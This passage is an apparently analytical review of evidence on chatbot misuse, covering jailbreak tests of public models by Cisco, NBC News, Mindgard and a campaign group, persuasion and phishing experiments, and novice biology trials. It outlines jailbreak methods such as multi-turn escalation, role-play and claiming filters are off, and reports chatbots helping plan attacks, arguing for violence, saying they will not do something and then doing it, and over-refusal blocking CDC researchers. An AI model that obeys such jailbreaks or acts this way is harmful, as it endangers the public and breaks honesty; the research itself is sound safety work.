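Classifiers and account bans protect only the copy of a model that runs on the developer's computers, and a bug bounty is much less useful when the developer cannot fix the copies that other people already have. Consistent with this, the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended commercial systems. But they broke weakly defended commercial systems about as quickly as open-weight models, so keeping a model's files private does not protect it unless the company also invests in safeguards.

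The institute estimates that the best open models in late 2025 were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If dangerous biological skills follow the same pattern, good safeguards on a leading closed model would delay misuse by less than a year, after which people could download a similar model and remove its refusals. The institute still considers the delay worthwhile. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about a capability and when criminals can practically use it. Governments can prepare during that time, for instance by strengthening the checks on DNA orders.

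Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, whereas safety tuning leaves that knowledge in the model. An attacker who strips the refusals from a filtered model should gain much less. The institute cites early evidence that removing certain sources can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but says it is still unclear how precise and effective the method is.

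People can also get round filtering. Someone who has the missing documents can train the model on them, or paste one into a conversation and ask for an explanation. A capable model may also be able to infer some of the missing information from the ordinary biology it has learned. If developers filter more widely to prevent that, the model becomes less useful to biologists, and gaps in its training are difficult to adjust afterwards, unlike a classifier's threshold.

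Filtering is more likely to work if the dangerous data are hard to obtain elsewhere. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat certain biological data like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). They are worried about AI that could design deadly viruses, a different danger from a chatbot explaining a known method. But restricting the data would also make it harder to restore filtered knowledge to an open-weight chatbot. The restrictions would have to apply before publication, because nobody can recall data once they have spread across the web.

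Developers have no comparable set of documents to remove from the training data to prevent incitement or manipulation. Models learn to persuade from speeches, advertisements, novels and letters, and a model trained without them would write poorly. A person who wants a manipulative letter from an open-weight model therefore only has to overcome its refusals, and removing those takes few resources.

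## Tests of public chatbots by journalists, campaigners and security firms

Companies usually hire red teams or cooperate with them, but journalists, campaigners and security firms can test a chatbot without anyone's permission. They often test the versions the public uses, so their results are good evidence that a failure can reach ordinary users. The results are weaker evidence of how often that happens, because testers choose which conversations to publish and often keep their prompts secret.

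### Where Cisco's 88% comes from

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco had drawn potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. According to Digital Trends' summary of the investigation, they steered each conversation gradually around the restrictions. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the newspaper that a persistent enough user can get past any model's protection. OpenAI's own tests had reportedly shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT.

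The headline of Constantin's article on these tests also mentions an 88% success rate. That figure almost certainly comes from another Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 commercial models and got its highest rate, 88.30%, on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. The rate pools requests on many subjects, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so it doesn't measure success with questions about biological weapons. Most subjects had only five attacks per model, too few to give a meaningful rate for any one of them.

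The study is more useful for comparing models. Conley and Chang used 2,006 single prompts on each model and an average of about 466 attacks that ran over several turns. In these longer attacks, the attacker could play a role, reword a refused request or escalate step by step. Seven of the 15 results show how much the models differed:

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
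|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often when the attacker continued the conversation. Amazon's models failed less often over several turns than on single prompts. This is odd because an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns should not make it harder to get the same request answered. The two tests must have differed in more than length, so the gap between the columns can't be attributed purely to longer conversations.

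Conley and Chang also scored each attack separately, and an average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. Attacks on Claude succeeded 11.16% of the time. If successes were independent, about 43% of Claude's conversations would contain at least one, but if they were concentrated in the same conversations, the share could be as low as 11%.

Grok 4.1 Fast failed about half as often with reasoning switched on, a much larger improvement than Ri and colleagues found in open-weight models. The comparison doesn't show whether Grok got better at detecting harmful requests or just refused more requests of every kind.

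The most relevant result for unrest is that single prompts obtained hate speech more often than any other type of content, at 27.53% across all the models. Profanity came next, at 26.46%, so a "success" in this test can be fairly trivial.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and standing instructions that surround a finished product. Cisco's team had also picked many of the prompts because they were hard for models to resist, and Conley and Chang used the success labels from the company's existing grading process without rechecking them. They state all this openly. But Cisco has a commercial interest in the results, since slides from Cisco (2025) advertise AI Defense, a product that attacks a customer's model, scores it and recommends guardrails. Customers would buy such protection for bare models like the ones tested.

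### One jailbreak on several OpenAI models

For NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), reporters used a single jailbreak to collect hundreds of harmful answers, including some about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They asked a chatbot an innocuous question, sent the jailbreak prompt, and then asked for something it would normally refuse, such as how to make a poison or defraud a bank.

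The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that ChatGPT still offered, and 49% of the time on GPT-5 mini. On OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, it worked in 243 of 250 attempts. The main GPT-5 model refused in all 20 tests, but that is too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if the jailbreak worked 14% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 20 refusals in 20 tests.

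GPT-5's refusals also protected users less than they might seem to, because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 mini once they reached a usage limit, which for free users was ten messages in five hours. A free user could therefore reach the weaker model just by continuing to chat, and a test of GPT-5 alone would not have covered it.

A smaller model can be more resistant to attack than a larger one, so developers and customers have to test each version separately. In Cisco's multi-turn test, 12.18% of attacks on GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded, about half the rate for the full GPT-5.4.

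NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with a series of questions about making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined. This counts only slightly in those companies' favour, because the reporters used a prompt that worked on OpenAI's models, and an attacker would look for one that worked on the model they wanted to use. Cisco's researchers got dangerous answers from both Claude and Gemini the following year.

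Jailbreaks succeeded most often on the open-weight models, but they add the least to the risk there, because anyone who downloads gpt-oss doesn't need one.

### What specialists made of the answers

Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. She found that individual steps often appeared correct and were sometimes technically advanced, but they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. The 97.2% success rate on the open-weight models therefore includes answers that would probably have failed in a laboratory, though ten answers from one model are too few to estimate how many.

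Scientists who test chatbots for AI companies gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations for the article that The Star reprinted in April 2026. The Times's reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Some of the conversations needed no jailbreak. One scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He said the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

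David Relman's conversation, in which a chatbot planned a massacre, is the most alarming in the article. It is also the weakest evidence about public products, because the company had hired him to test a model before its release. The chatbot offered ideas he had not thought to ask about. The company later added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. His confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, and nobody outside it can check whether the released version would give the same answers.

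Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied conversations with publicly available chatbots. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, but often just as a scientist interested in viruses. Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the economic damage they could do, and Claude produced a recipe for a toxin that would sterilise rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily.

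ChatGPT told Esvelt that it would not model how biological material, such as pollen, spreads through the air because the information would be too easy to misuse. It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. Researchers have found the same gap between safety statements and actions in reasoning models. OpenAI replied that the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, which is plausible for pollen. The more important question is whether the same method would work for more dangerous material. The experts disagreed about how much such answers matter.

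Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposals for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he too worried about experienced people using AI.

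The companies' main defence was that the chats were too vague to act on. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act. Google's own biologists judged its chats harmless and said the information was publicly available. These replies and the experts' concerns are partly about different users. An answer may be useless to a novice, who can't fill in the missing steps, and still save a trained microbiologist some planning. Developers have mostly designed their safeguards with novices in mind.

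Esvelt had made a related point in 2023 with a demonstration for a White House meeting. He asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen capable of mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting in a box. Unlike a transcript, the demonstration showed that someone could obtain the materials. But Esvelt is an expert who could tell that the instructions were right, and he stopped before assembly, the step where Palacios thinks an amateur would fail.

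In September 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported that it had jailbroken two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, the models also offered recommendations and further ideas of their own once jailbroken. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information was correct, so its finding covers only the first of the five links from an answer to harm. Like Cisco, Mindgard earns money when companies worry about such failures.

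Mindgard also said that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there. This danger differs from bad advice because the attacker would use the system itself to launch cyberattacks.

### Testers who posed as 13-year-old boys

In a study of chatbots and planned violence published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The testers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Testers also posed as teenagers for the Center's 2025 report *Fake Friend*.

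Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes the 18 scenarios as modeled on real attacks in the United States and the European Union, such as school shootings and knife attacks. The Center's own summary, which beSpacific reposted as *Killer Apps*, also lists bombings of religious targets and assassinations of prominent people. The testers signaled to each chatbot that they were interested in committing violence, then asked for help.

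Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of the scenarios, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly all of them, according to Calcalist. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and Claude was the only one that reliably tried to dissuade the user.

These failures look worse than the ones in Cisco's and NBC News' tests, because the testers did not need an elaborate disguise. The chatbots probably failed because the testers spread the evidence of intent across several messages, whereas the very high refusal rates that developers report are for plainly harmful requests. A question about rifles would be normal from a hunter, and only the boy's earlier messages make it dangerous, so a chatbot that processes each message mostly on its own will answer it. Claude's results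 suggest that developers can train chatbots to take the earlier messages into account and stop.

The measure is quite broad, though, because the Center counted assistance that included advice about rifles available in any gun shop. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot told an attacker anything they couldn't have found elsewhere. The figures for single products are also rough because there were only 18 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of possible attacks, a chatbot that helped in ten of them could have a true rate between about 31% and 78%. Perplexity and Claude are far enough apart for the difference to be real, but the middle of the ranking could easily change with other scenarios.

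For a vulnerable user, the lack of new information may not matter much. Character.AI told one tester to "beat the crap out of him". That contains no information, but an angry, undecided boy could take it as permission. Calcalist notes that such encouragement was unusual among the chatbots. The testers were also adults following a script, so their conversations can't show how a real 13-year-old would respond, or what a companion chatbot might say after weeks of contact.

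None of these tests covered organised unrest. An assassination or an attack on a place of worship can set off riots, but the testers asked about carrying out an attack, not about gathering a crowd. The evidence on incitement from public chatbots is therefore limited to results such as Cisco's on hate speech.

### What the testers kept back

NBC News withheld its jailbreak prompt because OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the weakness in several of the models. The New York Times left out the name of Relman's pathogen and other details, and Esvelt held back some conversations as too dangerous to share. These decisions are sensible, but when a scientist considers an answer too dangerous to print and a company considers it harmless, readers have to choose whom to believe. Showing the transcripts to seven outside experts was a good compromise, because they could disagree with both sides without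 anything dangerous being published.

Outside experts can't correct for the way the conversations were selected, though. Esvelt has spent years probing chatbots and gave the Times the results he found worrying. The article doesn't give the total number of conversations he held, and the safeguards would be much stronger if he needed 1,000 to get those results than if he needed 20. NBC News and the Center are more informative on this point because they also reported refusals.

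Some of the people and organizations involved have interests of their own. Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants the industry to restrict much more biological information to approved users. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses. The Center campaigns for tighter control of online platforms. These interests don't show that any transcript is false. The companies mostly dispute how dangerous the answers are, not whether their chatbots gave them.

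Repeating a test later is difficult even for someone who has the prompt. Google said that Esvelt's chats came from an earlier version of Gemini, and that its newest models no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. If that is true, nobody can now measure how common the failure was. The Times also cites a separate report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology requests, so the update may have fixed the known examples and little else.

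### How companies responded

Lior Rokach and Michael Fire of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev found a universal jailbreak that got several leading chatbots to explain such things as how to hack computer networks and make drugs. The original findings appeared online in late 2024, and the researchers also reported them to the companies. They described the companies' replies as "often inadequate", and many of the models were still vulnerable seven months after the discovery, according to Tech.co's *Study* (2025).

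This account comes only from the researchers, and a company may have been working on a fix without telling them. Still, an attack that works seven months after publication is harder to excuse than a new one. While a published jailbreak remains unfixed, attackers can use it instead of spending the hours that the UK institute's expert needed to find a new one.

OpenAI told NBC News that requests for help with mass harm break its rules, that it may ban users who keep making them, and that it constantly refines its models. OpenAI had invited people to report weaknesses in August 2025, and NBC News later sent in its findings. The company had also said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release, but one prompt later bypassed that model's safeguards 93% of the time. The threat of a ban is less useful against someone whose prompt nearly always works than against someone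 who needs many attempts.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing and was reviewing Mindgard's findings internally and discussing them with the firm. Because Kimi is an open-weight model, any fix will reach only the versions that Moonshot runs itself.

According to Esvelt, Anthropic responded to one of his findings by adjusting Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When Times reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an older model. The older model described in detail the conditions in which the microbe would destroy a crop. Sanderford told the Times that offering the older model was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That may be true on average, but in this case the older model gave information that the adjusted filters had blocked.

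Anthropic could close that gap by refusing every version of the question. Sanderford said the company already accepts some over-refusal of biology questions as a result of its caution. But over-refusal can have serious consequences. Digital Trends reported that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during the hantavirus outbreak.

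## Experiments on people: persuasion, conspiracy belief and fraud

A grader can judge whether a chatbot has written a persuasive lie, but only an experiment with people can show whether anyone believes it. Researchers have now run such experiments on tens of thousands of volunteers, in most cases without needing to jailbreak the chatbot. Most of the experiments measure opinions straight after a conversation, and a few measure small acts such as giving to charity.

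### Raising belief in conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what a jailbroken chatbot does to people's beliefs. It reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, then asked for a new rating.

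The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained further so that it almost never refused. A conversation of about five minutes raised belief by 13.6 points on average. The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with the same instructions, including permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 11.9 points. The 1.7-point gap could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 3.9. The two experiments also recruited participants separately, so even a clear gap might have come from differences between the two groups rather than from the guardrails.

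The gap is small because the standard model already argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version with extra training. GPT-4o's safety tuning did not cover this kind of request, so the result doesn't show that safety tuning is useless against persuasion.

The fourth experiment, which gives a better idea of what tuning can do, assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, all with their normal safeguards. The first three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Nobody in the study tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, and its resistance to a determined user remains untested.

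In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect on belief shrank to 4.6 points, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue, it kept 64% of its usual effect by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context. A filter that checks statements one at a time would miss this tactic. A propagandist would leave out the accuracy instruction, so the instruction protects people only if developers build it into the model.

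The experiments don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight away. In the first experiment, a second chatbot received the transcript and rebutted the false claims, and belief then fell 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Conditions for the correction were nearly ideal, because participants had just read a notice that the AI might have lied to them and the rebuttal dealt with exactly what they had heard. Someone misled at home would rarely get such a warning or a rebuttal that specific.

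The study also gives a hint about who is vulnerable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

### Whether models will argue for harmful acts

Conspiracy theories are a fairly mild test, since people discuss them openly. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would argue for much worse things by asking them to promote 600 statements, from harmless facts to calls for mass murder. Another model played the person to be persuaded, because trying such arguments on real people would be unethical.

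GPT-4o argued for 59 of 100 plainly harmful acts, including torture and random violence, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Its refusal training had evidently covered practical assistance and largely missed advocacy, which is what matters for incitement. Results from other models show that this gap can be closed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all requests to argue for such acts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus made an attempt in about 30% of cases.

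Removing the safeguards made more difference here than it did for conspiracy theories. After further training to remove refusals, the rate at which GPT-4o attempted persuasion rose from 48% to 93% on mass murder and from 83% to 100% on physical violence. Together with Costello's result, this suggests that a jailbreak adds roughly what the model previously refused to do, which may be a lot or nothing.

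However, Kowal and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these attempts at persuasion worked, and they could not have done so with a simulated listener. Their grading model also agreed with human labels on only 77% of the messages about harmful acts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion concern ordinary policy questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

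Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This may help explain why AI-written propaganda did no better than real propaganda in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants in that experiment read a fixed text, whereas a chatbot's main strength seems to be its ability to reply.

The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Models given it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. The instruction to supply facts also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. But a Llama model told to make things up became no more persuasive,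 so the errors seem to be a by-product of saying more.

A model's size mattered less than its training. For each reply, a small Llama model generated at least 12 candidates, and a second model built by the researchers chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who can run a small open-weight model could do the same, and refusals by the big commercial chatbots would not stop them.

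Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. The persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. Participants conversed by text and did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

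| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters study their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

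The AI won by writing much more than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. But the experiment did not allow anyone to paste in prepared text, so a propaganda office with a stock of written answers might close some of the gap with the AI.

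For the donation test, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The model therefore outperformed skilled people at changing what participants did, not just their opinions, although participants were giving away at most £1 that they had only just received.

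The effects faded a great deal. One month after the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 study again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave. Nobody has tested whether the effect would last if people talked to the chatbot regularly, as they do in everyday use.

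### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Fraud can succeed without a lasting change of opinion, because a brief lapse of attention is enough. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists on a trial of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. They first sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models. They made some requests bluntly, left the criminal purpose out of some, and in others claimed that the request was for research or that the safety filters were off. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one kind of request.

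The researchers then emailed 108 older volunteers from a large seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 18%) clicked on a link. One of them was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had nearly lost money to a real scam not long before.

The trial shows that phishing emails written by chatbots can get older people to click. It can't show uplift, because nobody received a phishing email written by a person, which might have worked as well or better. Clicking is also only the first step in a fraud, and the trial didn't test whether people would go on to hand over a password, because the link led to a page that explained the study. On the other hand, the volunteers knew the study was about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

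Jailbreaks played a smaller part than the paper's title suggests. Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta's AI. In the example they published, Heiding and Lermen told it that the aim was to scam older people, and it wrote the email without objection. The other models' numbers are too small to rank them. DeepSeek's 40 emails got no clicks, for example, but at the average click rate, a batch of 40 would get none by chance about one time in six.

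### A week of messages in a romance fraud

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends someone over weeks of text messages and then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the friendship stage on 22 volunteers, most of them university graduates. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two strangers on WhatsApp. One stranger was a person and the other a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers believed both were people. The chatbot waited before replying, made typing mistakes and got back in touch after long silences. One line in its instructions stopped it from admitting that it was an AI.

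On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also said they trusted the chatbot more, and they sent it at least 70% of their messages.

This trial includes a human comparison, but a weak one. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did the task as part of their jobs, whereas people in criminal compounds practise for months, often under threat of violence. The chatbot and the human also recommended different apps with different pretexts, so some volunteers may have preferred a productivity app to a puzzle game. With 22 people, a difference of six is statistically significant only if nobody said yes to the human and no to the chatbot. Another ten people dropped out before the end.

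The result is more convincing as evidence that a chatbot can keep up a false friendship for a week. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat. Real victims may be easier to deceive than these volunteers, since fraud gangs look for lonely, trusting people and drop the rest.

### From a changed opinion to collective action

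Costello's fourth experiment tested whether conversations with a chatbot changed what people were willing to post, as well as what they believed. Participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The three models that promoted the theories changed beliefs considerably, but the share of people willing to post in favour rose by at most about 9 percentage points, and the change was not statistically significant for any of the models. Chatbots that argued against the theories had a much larger effect on posting. People may be wary of publicly supporting a claim that could embarrass them.

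The experiment stopped there because the researchers did not think it ethical to have people publish conspiracy theories. No one could ethically run a trial that tried to start a riot, so the nearest evidence on political action comes from lawful and peaceful causes.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

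The methods that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 combinations of model and method in one experiment and eight methods in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a shift in opinion as a forecast of what people will do.

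Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The second effect is more worrying for unrest, because a riot does not need a majority and someone trying to start one could target only the few people who are already angry.

But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. Rioters can be hurt or arrested, and most people would go out only if they expected others to join them. A private conversation with a chatbot can make someone angrier without giving them any reason to expect a crowd. In one conversation that Costello's team published, a participant's belief in a theory about government spraying rose from 49 to 99, and the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. After the correction, the rating fell to 10. Anger that a conversation can raise and lower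 so quickly may fade before someone joins a riot, though nobody has tested this.

If most of the effect on opinion disappears within months, a slow campaign of private conversations would leave few people persuaded at any one time, and they would be scattered across the country. Someone hoping to start a riot would have to reach many people in the same place within days, probably after an event that had already upset them. None of these experiments tested a message sent at such a moment, when it might take much less skill to make people believe a rumour.

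### Volume and tailoring

Measuring how persuasive one message or conversation is may miss the main danger, because a weak message that reaches a million people can change more minds than a strong one that reaches 1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their study of expert persuaders that online content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness.

The argument is strongest for fraud, because every victim pays separately and the scammer can ignore everyone who doesn't respond. In the trial with older volunteers, about 4.5% of emails led to a click. At that rate, 10,000 delivered emails would produce about 450 clicks. Bulk email has to get past spam filters, but Heiding and Lermen point out that many filters look for known wording, and a chatbot can word every email differently.

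Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that fraud gangs still found forced labour cheaper than paying for a model to run long conversations from start to finish, although workers already used ChatGPT every day to translate and polish messages. The researchers mapped one division of a compound and found that 87% of its staff did scripted chatting that a model could take over. As models get cheaper, the gangs will have less reason to keep those workers.

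Sending more political messages helps to persuade people only if they pay attention. Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to the chatbots, often for around ten minutes. An agitator would have to find people willing to do the same without pay, and would need accounts that platforms don't close.

The evidence that tailoring messages to each person makes them more persuasive is weaker than commonly believed. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions nine further details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points to the effect on average and never more than one point. Even without this information, the chatbot could adapt to each person by answering their objections as they came up. The study tested persuasion on policy questions, so its results may not apply to fraud, where knowing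 the name of someone's grandchild could matter a great deal.

Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact. Fraud gangs use their first messages to find out who has money and who is lonely, and the petition experiments suggest that an agitator would do best with people who already agree. A chatbot could do this sorting cheaply, but the researchers recruited the participants themselves, so the experiments don't show how well a chatbot would choose targets.

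## Trials with novices in biology, on paper and in the laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether chatbots help novices with biology, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people working at a computer did several times better with chatbots than with the internet alone. In the other, done in a laboratory, chatbots made no clear difference to how many people finished. Both trials used leading models from mid-2025, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference.

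### Eight sets of tasks at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Many were multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, with up to an hour and a half for each. Others involved programming, and the longest, a design exercise in virology, could take 13 hours. People in the chatbot condition could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The others had ordinary internet access.

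The headline figure, that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, and most answers were still wrong.

The participants belonged to two cohorts. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They switched between chatbots and the internet from task to task, so the researchers could compare each person's results with each tool. This keeps differences in ability from skewing the comparison, but six of the eight sets of results depend on just these ten people. The other 47 participants had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with or without chatbots, so a few unusually able people in one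 group could have shifted the result.

Participants knew whether they had chatbots, and one without them wrote that they "would have been hugely helpful here". Most people on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, and anyone could stop after half an hour without progress. Someone without chatbots who expected to fail could therefore give up early, which would make the chatbots look more useful than they were.

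One of the eight sets came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests practical knowledge of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the best model beat 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. In the new trial, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with chatbots, compared with 22.2% for experts without chatbots. The test gives no credit for partly right answers, so the 5.1% score may understate what the internet group understood. But the chatbot group also did better on a measure that gave partial credit.

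Novices with chatbots outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The comparison favours the novices, though, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also doesn't show how much a chatbot would help an expert.

Chatbots working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the chatbots scored 49.2%, about twice the novices' 25.3%. The novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers, and those who deferred more to the chatbots tended to do better. Novices with chatbots were also right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident, and such overconfidence could waste weeks in a laboratory.

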